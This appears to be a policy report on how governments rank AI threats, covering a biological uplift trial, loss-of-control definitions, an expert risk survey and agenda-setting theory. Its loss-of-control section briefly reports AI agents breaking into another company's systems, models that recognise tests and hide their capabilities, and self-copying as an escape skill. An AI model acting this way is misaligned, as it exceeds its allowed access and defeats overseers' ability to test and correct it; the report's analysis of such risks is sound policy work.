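Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, which consisted of three of the five tasks, compared with five people without AI (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all the participants. People in the AI group also tended to get further before they failed. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

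The low success rates made the trial much less informative than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core sequence. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the low end, AI would make novices about a quarter less likely to succeed, perhaps because they waste time on wrong answers. A minister who believed the upper figure might consider it urgent to restrict access to models for biosecurity, while one who believed the lower figure would have little reason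 to do so. The estimate gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive, so the finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that AI had no effect.

The interval does make a very large effect unlikely, at least for novices using models from mid-2025. This is useful because governments care about how uplift changes the chance of an actual epidemic. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found fivefold uplift. Even the top of the trial's interval is well below fivefold. The forecasters' estimates of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, so an inconclusive trial can still reduce disagreement.

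### Why the trial did not settle the matter

Two months before the trial's results came out, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. The trial does not flatly contradict this. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with AI completed one of the more basic tasks, against 63% of those without. But being able to do one more step is still far from being able to do all of them.

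Many experts attribute the novices' failures to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and can hardly learn from text. If they are right, better models will not help novices much. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, offered another explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, based on the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. On one task, 56 people in the AI group appeared to have chosen the right materials but only 12 finished, which suggested that most had failed at the practical work. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that the original count implied.

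Many of the others had followed bad advice at a stage that can be done entirely on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they expect future trials to find more uplift. This is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it in a laboratory. The researchers point out that the participants who received bad advice might have failed later anyway.

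Specialists also disagree about how much protection inexperience provides. In December 2025, two RAND scientists demonstrated that commercially available models could help with a difficult stage of making a virus. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told the Hindustan Times that producing a working virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) side with RAND in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. They and their SecureBio colleagues, who together have about 60 years of laboratory experience, argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills, so relying on inexperience is a poor security strategy. Both sides agree that models give good answers to hard questions, but they disagree about how much of the whole job consists of answering questions, which a question-and-answer test cannot show.

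Newer human trials have not resolved this. In the most recent, in 2026, the AI developer Reflection tested whether its model Beam helped novices plan a biological attack more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offered material uplift. That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the sample was small and included a significant outlier, nobody did any laboratory work, and the main comparison was with another AI model. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, but for now the best laboratory evidence concerns models that were more than a year old by the autumn of 2026.

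### Loss of control: what would count as evidence

Tests for loss of control first need an agreed definition of the term, but Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found no consensus. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would count an AI system operating beyond the scope its designers intended as loss of control. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term for situations with no clear path to regaining control, while the European code of practice doesn't require the loss to be irreversible. OpenAI has admitted that its models broke into Hugging Face. That break-in would probably count under the senators' definition but not under the International AI Safety Report's, since people regained control.

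Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control, based on how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. A *deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They separate deviations from the other two using an economic threshold from the American Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011, which would help a government compare an AI incident with other emergencies. They warn that without such distinctions, officials may "cry wolf" over minor events and then dismiss the whole subject as speculative.

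Tests can show whether a model has the skills it would need to escape control, such as copying itself to another computer. In December 2025 AISI reported early signs of capabilities linked to autonomy, but only in tightly controlled experiments, and said no model had behaved harmfully of its own accord, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. That finding covered the models AISI had tested, in the conditions it had set up. Within a year, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

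A reassuring result is also harder to interpret here than in the other domains. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, warns that some models can tell when they are being tested and may hide what they can do or want (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). An examiner can usually assume that a virologist who fails an exam did not know the answers, but a model that behaves well in a test for loss of control may be safe or may have recognised the test. More tests of the same kind would not remove this doubt. Developers now also use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, so people may struggle to check the overseers.

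Incidents avoid part of this difficulty because they happen outside tests. They can show that agents exceed their instructions in practice and that ordinary security measures sometimes fail to stop them. But people eventually contained the incidents that governments know about, so the record has no example of the severe case and can't be used to estimate how often one would occur. A run of contained incidents could mean that containment works, or that agents are becoming more likely to do something nobody can contain.

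### Why a clear score can raise a threat's priority

These differences affect when ministers hear about a threat and what they can do with the information. AISI could report that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over an entire simulated network and say when this had become possible, which gave officials a specific event to react to. The biological trial came out in February 2026, and specialists were still arguing in November about what it meant. A minister briefed on the trial would have heard, correctly, that AI had no significant effect, that it probably had a modest effect, and that the models tested were out of date.

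Cyber tests are also quicker and cheaper to repeat, which makes the difference larger. The biological trial would have taken almost 24,000 hours of participants' time if everyone had attended every session, and the results were published six months after the last session. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took less than a day. The simulation took months to build, but AISI can now use it on other companies' models, and says it plans to. Cyber evidence can therefore keep up with new models in a way that laboratory evidence can't, so officials who ask for the latest information on AI risk will usually receive more about cyber.

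This may bias how governments set priorities. Suppose two threats are equally dangerous and remain so as AI improves, but researchers can measure only one of them well. Each improvement in AI will produce new evidence about the measurable threat and more argument about the other. Officials who act only on solid evidence will increase spending on the measurable threat each time.

SecureBio makes a similar argument. It notes that Mythos surprised policymakers even though cyber experts had warned about frontier models for years and had a fairly clear idea of which milestones mattered. In biology, policymakers might be surprised both by when a dangerous capability appears and by what counts as one. SecureBio designs biological tests and would benefit if governments bought more of them, but its point about thresholds does not depend on that interest.

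Measurability is unlikely to be the only reason ministers pay attention to cyber threats. Cyberattacks also have victims now. The Jakarta Post lists the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department among recent targets of AI-assisted attacks, and these attacks would have had ministers' attention without any test. A rising score also doesn't guarantee attention. AISI reported in December 2025 that its cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months and that a model had completed an expert-level task for the first time, but the alarm came only in April. Ministers probably find a doubling time less meaningful than a simulated company losing control of its whole network.

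Governments can also reasonably spend more where the evidence is better, since money spent on a poorly understood threat may achieve nothing. But that is a reason to study biological threats and loss of control, and studying them costs far less than preparing for either. Weak evidence of danger doesn't show that the danger is small. After the trial, for example, a government still had to consider that AI might have more than doubled a novice's chance of success.

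### What 272 experts thought

When tests can't compare threats, governments can ask people who study them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports the largest recent attempt, a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks in late 2025. The survey used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts give their ratings and reasons anonymously, read what the others wrote, and may then change their ratings. This removes some disagreements that come from misunderstanding the question, and anonymity makes it harder for famous participants to sway the rest.

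Experts estimated how likely each risk in their own field was to cause different levels of harm over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of damage, or civilisation-scale intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The five risks below had the highest average severity, assuming governments and companies continued as they were.

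| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe within five years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

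The average severities are so close that the order means almost nothing. The chances of catastrophe differ more, but most of their intervals overlap.

One category combines cyberattacks and biological weapons with chemical, nuclear and autonomous weapons, which is the study's most important limitation for this report. The experts' average of 21.0% could reflect a belief that a $100 billion cyberattack is fairly likely and an engineered epidemic very unlikely, or the reverse, and these beliefs would call for very different budgets. A minister therefore cannot use the study to decide whether to worry more about cyber or biology. The category for dangerous capabilities doesn't separate the two threats either, because it includes both hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse or from an AI system acting on its own. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the two categories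 overlap.

The definition of catastrophe adds to the problem because it treats a million deaths as equivalent to $100 billion of damage, or $100,000 per death. An attack that shut down banks and ports for long enough could count as catastrophic without killing anyone. An expert thinking about money would probably give cyberattacks a high score, while one thinking about deaths would have more reason to worry about pathogens. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may have had different harms in mind for the same risk.

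The experts also rated a scenario in which governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Their estimate of the chance of catastrophe fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 17% to 9% for misaligned AI, the risk in the survey closest to loss of control. These estimates partly address Cox's objection that a risk's rating does not show how much anyone could reduce it, but they are not enough to guide spending. The survey did not specify any measures or their cost, so each expert may have imagined a different policy. Some risks may also have fallen more than others partly because they started higher.

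Governments should treat the percentages as opinions. Saeri and colleagues say their figures agree with those on forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, so the true figure for weapons and cyberattacks could be nearer 2% than 21%. The experts also put at least a 10% chance of catastrophe on 18 of the 24 risks. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% or more. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably linked and they did not ask the experts about the combined chance. Still, separate estimates add up quickly when specialists each judge the risks in their own field.

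When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, the order was somewhat different. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by concentration of power and then disinformation. Relying too heavily on AI ranked eighth as a concern but only twentieth for severity. Experts had rated severity only in their own fields but chose their top concerns from the whole list, so Saeri and colleagues suggest that salience may have affected the choices. If so, specialists are subject to some of the same influence as ministers and journalists. But the experts answered before Mythos, so the events of April 2026 cannot explain their concern about cyberattacks.

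### What the consensus reports add

The Singapore Consensus covers cyber misuse, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control but does not rank them. Bengio and colleagues describe a sharp rise in cyber misuse and say new models had increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. In biology and chemistry, they report that models had surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests and that people could consistently get round the safeguards.

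Their recommendations for research closely follow the evidence. For cyber, they want harder tests, because models are catching up with the existing ones. For biology, they want more studies of uplift and practical thresholds for how much uplift is too much. For loss of control, they want tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. A government that funded this research would get better cyber scores fairly soon, but might wait years for a loss-of-control score it could trust.

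They also estimate that models anyone can download are three to twelve months behind the best commercial ones. This limits how long a government can wait for clearer evidence, because a company can restrict a commercial model after a worrying trial, but nobody can recall one that people have already downloaded. If the gap is twelve months, downloadable models about as capable as those used in the 2025 trial would have been available by the time Rodriguez and colleagues published their reanalysis.

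Another group of experts, convened by the China-based World Internet Conference, did set priorities. In November 2026 its *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) named misuse and crime, the reliability of information, and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It placed loss of control and the spread of dangerous capabilities in a separate class of catastrophic risks, whose triggers it described as poorly understood. The order partly reflects which risks have already caused visible harm, as these come first.

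The World Internet Conference recommends different treatment for different kinds of harm, and does not conclude that governments should leave the poorly understood risks until later. Where harm is frequent and spreads fast, it says governments should respond quickly and contain it. Where harm might be widespread and hard to reverse, it says developers should test for dangerous capabilities before release, agree thresholds in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. These precautions are sensible because there is no time to learn from the first case if the harm is irreversible. But the approach relies most on testing for biological and loss-of-control risks, where test results are least conclusive.

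## How an issue reaches the top of the government agenda

The agenda is the few issues that decision-makers are seriously considering at a given time. Britain's risk register has 95 entries, more than any prime minister can think seriously about in a week. Signé (2026) writes in *From agenda setting to policy adoption* that local, national and global policymakers all face more complex problems than they have attention and resources for. Only some problems therefore reach the agenda, and some of those never lead to a policy.

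Jones and Baumgartner (2005) argue in *The Politics of Attention* that governments seldom lack information. Agencies, companies, academics and campaigners all press it on officials, and much of it is uncertain or biased. If an agency keeps quiet, ministers may rely on a competitor's account instead. On this view, agenda-setting is the process of deciding which information to act on. An official who neglects biological risk has probably received reports about it but spent the time on other issues.

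The four best-known theories of how issues reach the top of the government agenda all predate modern AI. They differ on what moves an issue up, but none assumes that the most dangerous threat comes first.

### A problem, a solution and the right politics

John Kingdon set out the most influential theory in his book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an account of how governments make policy when a problem can be understood in more than one way. Kingdon described three streams of activity that run largely independently.

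In the problem stream, people use statistics, dramatic events and evidence of how well existing programmes are working to try to persuade the government that a condition needs action. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) lists the main tests a proposal has to pass: it must be technically feasible, affordable and compatible with policymakers' values. The politics stream consists of the public mood, interest group activity and the make-up of the government.

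When the three streams come together, they open a policy window, a limited period in which the government can adopt a policy that was previously blocked. Someone has to connect the problem to a solution before the window closes. Political scientists call the people who do this policy entrepreneurs, and they may be officials, researchers or lobbyists. Because the streams are separate, a proposal may be years older than the problem it ends up addressing. If no proposal exists for a new threat, the window may close while specialists are still writing one.

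Under Kingdon's theory, cyber is the AI threat best placed to reach the top of the agenda. When Mythos alarmed Washington, agencies already issued security directives and handled reports of software flaws, and the President could expand their work by signing an order. Biological risk also has agencies and proposals, but its problem stream is weaker because the test results are hard to interpret. Incidents point to a problem with loss of control, but there is no agreed remedy and no long-established department to apply one. Proposals against political manipulation face objections over values, since a government that decides which political messages are deceptive invites accusations of censorship. These differences have little to do with how much harm each threat could cause.

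A policy entrepreneur can partly overcome a handicap by borrowing a solution meant for another threat. Kanishka Narayan's plan to cover loss of control in a cyber security bill seems to be an example. SecureBio did something similar with the title of its warning about biology, *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, which linked its subject to an event officials already remembered.

SecureBio's title is an example of framing. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, explains that an issue frame simplifies a complicated subject by stressing some features and leaving out others. A frame can affect who has authority over the subject. Officials who regard a frontier model mainly as a hacking tool will turn to the National Security Agency, while those who regard it mainly as a laboratory adviser will turn to biologists. Elites and regulated companies tend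 to control policy on complex subjects that the public ignores, so campaigners who want a wider debate may describe the issue in terms of who gains and who loses.

### Events and the groups that use them

Thomas Birkland studied the dramatic events in Kingdon's problem stream more closely. According to Schiff's summary, Birkland and a co-author define a focusing event as one that is sudden, relatively uncommon, typically harmful and restricted to a particular place. An earthquake or an oil spill easily fits this strict definition.

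In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents. He found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field, and some led interest groups to mobilise. The groups often tried to expand the issue or to contain it. After a chemical leak, for example, an environmental group might demand new rules for the whole industry while the company blamed one faulty valve. The outcome depended on the kind of event and on which groups were active in the field. According to *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopaedia entry on focusing events, not every event becomes a focusing event. For an event to change policy, policymakers also have to pay attention to the problems it reveals and learn from them.

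To reach the top of the agenda, a threat needs organised groups as well as events. Cyberattacks happen regularly, and the security industry has experts to explain them and products to sell. An epidemic started with the help of AI would be a focusing event by any definition, but biosecurity groups can't point to one.

For loss of control, the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fits the strict definition fairly well, since it was sudden and unusual and harmed an identifiable company. Groups can still argue about what kind of event it was. If officials accept it as an ordinary security failure, it will increase attention to cyber risks, even though some researchers would count it as evidence about loss of control. The number of incidents in a domain is therefore a poor guide to how much attention it will get.

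### Long stability and sudden bursts

In many fields, a small circle of officials, legislators and interest groups handles policy from day to day. Jones and Baumgartner, who first set out their theory in a 1993 book, argue that such circles often work with a very incomplete picture of their subject and filter out information that does not fit it. People who wanted higher farm output once ignored what pesticides did to the environment, and supporters of civilian nuclear power also disregarded environmental problems.

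The missing information may eventually reach the government by another route, such as a different committee or agency. Policy then changes abruptly, because the old arrangement has held back change for so long. Political scientists call this pattern punctuated equilibrium. For example, suppose a danger grows by one unit a year and officials act only when policy has fallen five units behind. In ten years they will make two changes of five units each and do nothing in the other eight years.

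According to incrementalism, an older theory, policymakers make small adjustments to what they did before. Jones and Baumgartner point out that this theory tacitly assumes officials respond in proportion to the information they receive. They think this is impossible for any complex institution, partly because human attention is limited. Institutions give some information far too much weight and ignore some entirely.

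The response to AISI's cyber results seems to fit this account, since ministers became alarmed only in April 2026, months after AISI first reported how fast models were improving. If biological and loss-of-control risks follow the same course, governments will do too little about them for years and may then do too much at once. Until then, a risk's low place on the agenda would be a poor measure of the danger.

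Jones and Baumgartner are fairly optimistic about democracies despite all this, because competing sources of information make it hard to ignore a problem forever. That is reassuring for harms that build up slowly, but much less so for an epidemic, where the first information officials can't ignore might be the outbreak itself.

### The decline that follows alarm

Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, examined how issues lose attention. He noted that American concern about the environment had grown much faster than the environment had changed, and proposed that public attention goes through a five-stage cycle.

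At first some experts are alarmed but the public is not. Then a dramatic series of events alarms the public, and people are confident that the government can solve the problem fairly quickly. In the third stage people find out what they would have to give up to solve it. Cars cause smog, for example, but millions of people want to keep driving. Interest gradually declines in the fourth stage, usually while some newer issue is causing alarm. In the last stage the problem attracts attention only now and then, but the agencies and programmes set up to deal with it almost always survive. For this reason, Downs expected an issue that had been through the cycle to get more attention on average than one the public had never discovered.

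Downs thought an issue was likely to go through the cycle if it hurt a minority of people, resulted from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and was not exciting or no longer so. AI-assisted cyberattack has the first two features, since most people never suffer a serious attack and many people and companies benefit from the models that make attacks easier. It may not have the third, because new attacks and new models keep making news. Cyberattacks may therefore hold public attention longer than Downs's cycle suggests, although interest could still fall when hospitals and water companies learn how much it costs to replace old systems.

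Downs argued that conditions are usually far worse before the public notices a problem than afterwards, citing racism, poverty and malnutrition in the United States. This part of his theory may not apply to AI, because AI models continue to improve whether or not anyone is worried about them. Public attention could therefore fall while the danger is still growing.

Downs offered little systematic evidence for the cycle. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested it by counting changes in the organisation of the American federal government. These changes did come in cycles, at different times in different fields, and peaked when public concern was greatest or just after. People who want a permanent office for a threat therefore have little time to get one, and need a design ready. The office may outlast the concern, as with NIST's AI safety institute, which dates from an earlier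 wave of worry about AI and still tests models under another name.

### Measuring how concentrated attention is

People often claim that one threat dominates the agenda, and a simple measure can help to check this. It starts with each domain's share of attention, such as its share of speeches, hearings or official documents. If *p* is a domain's share and *n* is the number of domains, the measure is:

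H = −Σ p ln p / ln n

The calculation multiplies each share by its natural logarithm, adds the results, reverses the sign and divides by the natural logarithm of the number of domains. A domain with no attention adds nothing to the sum. The result ranges from 0, when one domain gets all the attention, to 1, when every domain gets an equal share. With four domains, shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 0.68.

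This is the normalised form of Shannon's entropy, which Lewallen's *Big & rich* (2026) describes as the most common way to measure the diversity of attention. The main alternative, the inverse Herfindahl index, is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Boydstun, Bevan and Thomas compared the two in simulations and on three real datasets in *The Importance of Attention Diversity and How to Measure It* (2014), and preferred entropy because the Herfindahl measures are less sensitive. The difference matters for neglected threats. If the shares change from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.7, 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, two threats almost disappear. Normalised entropy falls by about a quarter, from 0.68 to 0.50, while the inverse Herfindahl index falls by less than a tenth, from 1.92 to 1.76.

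The result also depends on how the analyst divides the threats. If the last 0.1 covers loss of control, and the analyst splits it into misalignment and loss of human control, as the Alan Turing Institute does, there are five domains with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The measure drops from 0.68 to 0.63, although officials have not changed what they do. Without the division by ln *n*, entropy would rise from 0.94 to 1.01. Boydstun and colleagues advise choosing between the two versions according to whether changes in the number of possible issues are meaningful. For tracking AI threats over time, it is safest to fix the list of domains at the start.

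Attention can also become more concentrated on one threat without crowding out the others. Suppose ministers hold 100 meetings on AI threats in one year, 25 on each of four domains. The next year they hold 300, with 210 on cyber and 30 on each of the others. The measure falls from 1 to 0.68, even though every other threat gets five more meetings than before. Showing crowding out therefore requires the totals as well as the shares. A score of 1 is also not the right target, because balanced preparedness need not mean dividing attention equally.

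### What studies of AI policy have found

For his 2023 study, Schiff analysed 63 federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020, which the government had collected on AI.gov. He labelled the problems, solutions, events and frames mentioned in more than 4,100 paragraphs from about 2,300 pages. Most of the documents came from the executive branch, so the study provides little evidence about Congress or lobbying. Schiff did all the labelling himself, so there is no measure of whether another reader would have agreed with him.

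He defined focusing events more broadly than Birkland did, including technical advances, military developments and AI's performance in games as well as scandals, disasters and protests. Almost 96% of the events in the documents were economic, technical or military. Only ten documents mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, even though wrongful arrests and crashes of self-driving cars had received wide publicity. Harm to identifiable people was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for an event to reach this agenda.

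The study also shows that counting mentions can be misleading. Schiff compared three frames: AI as a source of innovation, as an ethical issue and as a geopolitical one. They appeared in 59, 57 and 37 of the documents respectively, which gives a normalised entropy of 0.98, where 1 is perfect balance. But innovation was the most frequent frame in 40 documents, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four, which gives an entropy of only 0.69. Ethics often appeared in introductions and mission statements but received less space in the detailed proposals.

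Value alignment, probably the problem in Schiff's list closest to loss of control, was in a group with fairness, inequality, human rights and vulnerable people. Together these five accounted for only about 16% of all mentions of problems. The four most common solutions, which made up 53% of the total, were cooperation, research and wider use of AI, access to data, and training.

Schiff suggests explanations close to Kingdon's theory. Policymakers may have preferred problems with technical fixes, and may have found proposals such as strict regulation incompatible with their values. Agencies also interpreted AI in terms of their existing work. The road safety agency, for example, was comfortable addressing the cybersecurity of self-driving cars but not social inequality. Schiff says other explanations remain possible, including a lack of skilled policy entrepreneurs. He groups misuse by hostile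 actors into one category, so his categories can't be used to tell whether officials paid more attention to cyber or biological threats.

In his 2024 study, Schiff tested whether the public leads politicians. He collected about 4.9 million public messages with the hashtag #AI from Twitter (now X), 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019, and compared the weekly numbers. When public messages rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more messages that week, 22% above their average of 6.7. The effect of Congress on the public was only about 2%. Results from a second model, which covered effects over the following weeks, also suggested that the public led Congress.

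The rise was 20% for messages about innovation and 13% for messages about ethics, but only the first was statistically significant. Schiff concludes that the public had no special influence on ethical questions, but the two estimates are close enough that the difference could be due to chance. The share of Congress's AI messages that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half in three years, with no comparable rise among the public, so experts and journalists may have persuaded politicians directly.

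Schiff is cautious about claiming causation, because a new AI product could lead both the public and Congress to send more messages without either influencing the other. People who use the hashtag #AI are also not typical voters. The study suggests that an alert minority can shift politicians' attention, at least for a week or two, but whether this affects budgets is a separate question.

*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) examines British policy after companies released ChatGPT and other prominent generative models in late 2022 and early 2023. The releases led to widespread talk of an existential threat to humanity. Cheung finds that the government changed its approach to AI in response to this perceived crisis and to the framing of AI as a threat to humanity's public interest. Because the study covers only one country, it is hard to tell whether the framing caused the change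 or gave ministers a way to justify it.

The British case fits poorly with the idea that threats with ready solutions reach the agenda first, because nobody had a proven remedy for an existential threat from AI in 2023. A defender of Kingdon could reply that governments did have a ready solution, which was to set up an institute and commission research. That may be correct, but it makes the theory harder to disprove, because governments could respond to almost any threat that way.

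### Explaining is easier than predicting

All four theories can explain why cyber rose to the top in 2026. It had agencies and solutions, organised groups, a long period of neglected warnings and a dramatic moment of alarm. But if biology had risen instead, a political scientist could have explained that too, by citing the large biodefence establishment and the public's memory of Covid-19. *John W. Kingdon*, a handbook chapter on his book, identifies the joining of the streams and the window of opportunity as potentially the book's most theoretically difficult parts. A forecaster would need these parts most, but the idea of a window cannot help anyone plan if the only sign of an open one is that a policy got through.

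A fairer test is to say in advance what would count against each theory.

| Theory | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Kingdon | Loss of control gets a strong law of its own before anyone has a workable remedy |
| Birkland | A serious AI incident that organised groups publicise leaves the agenda unchanged |
| Jones and Baumgartner | Spending on each threat follows the evidence in small, regular steps |
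| Downs | Public concern about AI-assisted cyberattack stays equally high for years after its costs become clear |

Even with these tests, some failures could be explained away, because Birkland's theory allows for events that fail to focus attention and Downs said that the length of each stage could vary. The theories are more useful for identifying what a neglected threat lacks, such as a workable proposal or an organised group, than for predicting which threat will reach the top of the agenda next.

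Mythos is a particular problem for the theory of focusing events. Its release was sudden and unusual, but it had no victims and no specific location. Under the strict definition it was therefore not a focusing event, and the theory does not explain the most important change in AI priorities in 2026. Broadening the definition to include anything that attracts a lot of attention would cover Mythos, but it would make the explanation circular.

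According to the encyclopaedia entry, focusing events can reveal potential future harms as well as current ones. Researchers could therefore define a focusing release by features they can observe beforehand, such as the first success on a government test that officials had expected models to fail. GPT-6.2 Astra's success on AISI's Zero Energy test in December 2026 met that condition. If it affects the agenda much less than Mythos did, the novelty of Mythos or the politics of that spring probably mattered more than the capability.

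## What earlier crises did to the balance of preparedness

When one threat becomes a government's top priority, preparations for others can lose money and staff, but they do not always. Auditors and scholars have recorded some of the effects on preparedness for other threats when governments responded to crises since 2001, including terrorist attacks, bank failures, ransomware and a pandemic. The best evidence comes from the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, because Hurricane Katrina tested the country's other preparations four years later.

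### Three possible outcomes

The first possible outcome is crowding out, in which one threat loses attention or resources because another has gained them. The second is expansion, in which the government pays for its response to the new threat with new money, and resources for other threats stay the same or grow. The third is spillover, in which capacity built for one threat helps with another. All three can happen at once. For example, a government might double its security budget, move its best planners to the new threat, and buy radios that are useful in any emergency.

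| Outcome | Evidence for it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | Other threats get less money, staff or training than they would otherwise have had | A falling share of a growing total |
| Expansion | The total rises and other threats keep at least the resources they could have expected | New money can arrive while experienced staff leave |
| Spillover | Equipment, plans or people meant for one threat work well in a different emergency | Officials may call a purchase dual-use just to get it approved |

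Comparing spending before and after a crisis isn't enough to identify crowding out. Suppose a flood programme costs $100 million and has been growing by 5% a year. At that rate it would have reached about $110 million two years after a terrorist attack, but it gets $104 million. The programme has grown but still lost about $6 million to the new priority. This loss is hard to measure because nobody can observe the $110 million.

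### Preparedness grants after September 2001

In July 2005, the month before Hurricane Katrina, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published a study of federal grants to police, fire and other emergency services. *Homeland Security* (2005) reports that Congress gave almost $2.4 billion that year to three grant programmes with an explicit focus on terrorism and about $960 million to programmes for all hazards, so about 71% of the money went to terrorism. Awards by the office that ran the main terrorism grants had grown from about $91 million in 2001 to about $2.7 billion in 2003, according to a separate GAO audit of how officials managed the grants, also titled *Homeland Security*.

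The all-hazards grants grew substantially between 2001 and 2005, though more slowly than the terrorism grants, so the amounts suggest expansion even though the 71% share suggests crowding out. The administration's proposal for 2006, by contrast, would have raised the terrorism grants to about $2.6 billion and cut the all-hazards grants to about $720 million, mostly by giving less to fire departments. Nearly all the extra terrorism money would have had to be useful in natural disasters to make up for that cut. This was only a proposal, but it suggests how expansion can turn into crowding out once the total stops growing quickly.

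In principle, much of the preparation for terrorism could also help with other disasters, and vice versa. The Department of Homeland Security had listed 36 capabilities that emergency services needed, and GAO found that 30 of them applied both to terrorist attacks and to natural or accidental disasters. Rescuers have to search a collapsed building whether a bomb or an earthquake brought it down. The main exception was prevention, where all the capabilities concerned terrorism because intelligence work can stop a terrorist but not a hurricane.

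Many local officials doubted that the programmes worked this way in practice. Of the 39 emergency services that answered GAO's questions, 31 disagreed that the department's training, exercises and grants focused on all hazards. GAO had not chosen the services at random, so their answers may not be typical. Officials in Alabama said that federal rules required them to include terrorism in almost all of their roughly 50 exercises a year, even though evacuations, power cuts and shelters involve much the same procedures in any emergency. A terrorism exercise could therefore still have been good practice for a hurricane.

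### What happened to the emergency management agency

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads the federal response to disasters, fared worse than the grant programmes. It became part of the new Department of Homeland Security in 2003. In January 2004 the department moved many of FEMA's preparedness grants to an office with a background in law enforcement. Michael Brown, FEMA's director, had objected that this would cut the agency off from the local responders it was supposed to support.

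*A Failure of Initiative*, the House of Representatives' report on Hurricane Katrina, describes a FEMA with about 500 vacancies in a workforce of around 2,500 when the hurricane struck, and with temporary directors in eight of its ten regions. *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter of the Senate inquiry's report, adds that the national teams meant to take charge at a disaster had shrunk from at least 125 members each to about 25. In June 2004, FEMA's senior field officers had warned Michael Brown, who led the agency, that the teams had no money for training or equipment. The Department of Homeland Security also refused FEMA's request for $100 million to plan for catastrophes.

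It is less clear how much of FEMA's own budget had gone elsewhere. Brown claimed that the agency had lost 14.8% of its discretionary funding since joining the department. The department's finance chief replied that much of this money had gone to other offices along with the functions they took over, or had paid for setting up the department. He conceded that the department had taken $25 million from FEMA's base budget.

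### What the Katrina inquiries concluded

Several inquiries blamed the poor response to Hurricane Katrina at least partly on the focus on terrorism. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that this focus had left the department unable to deal with the hurricane's aftermath, according to WAMC's *Report Slams Homeland Response to Katrina* (2006). The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says to Scrap FEMA* reports that senators accused the administration of focusing on terrorism at the expense of disaster preparedness. The House inquiry concluded that problems with staffing, training and organisation had made FEMA's poor performance "all but inevitable" in a disaster of that size.

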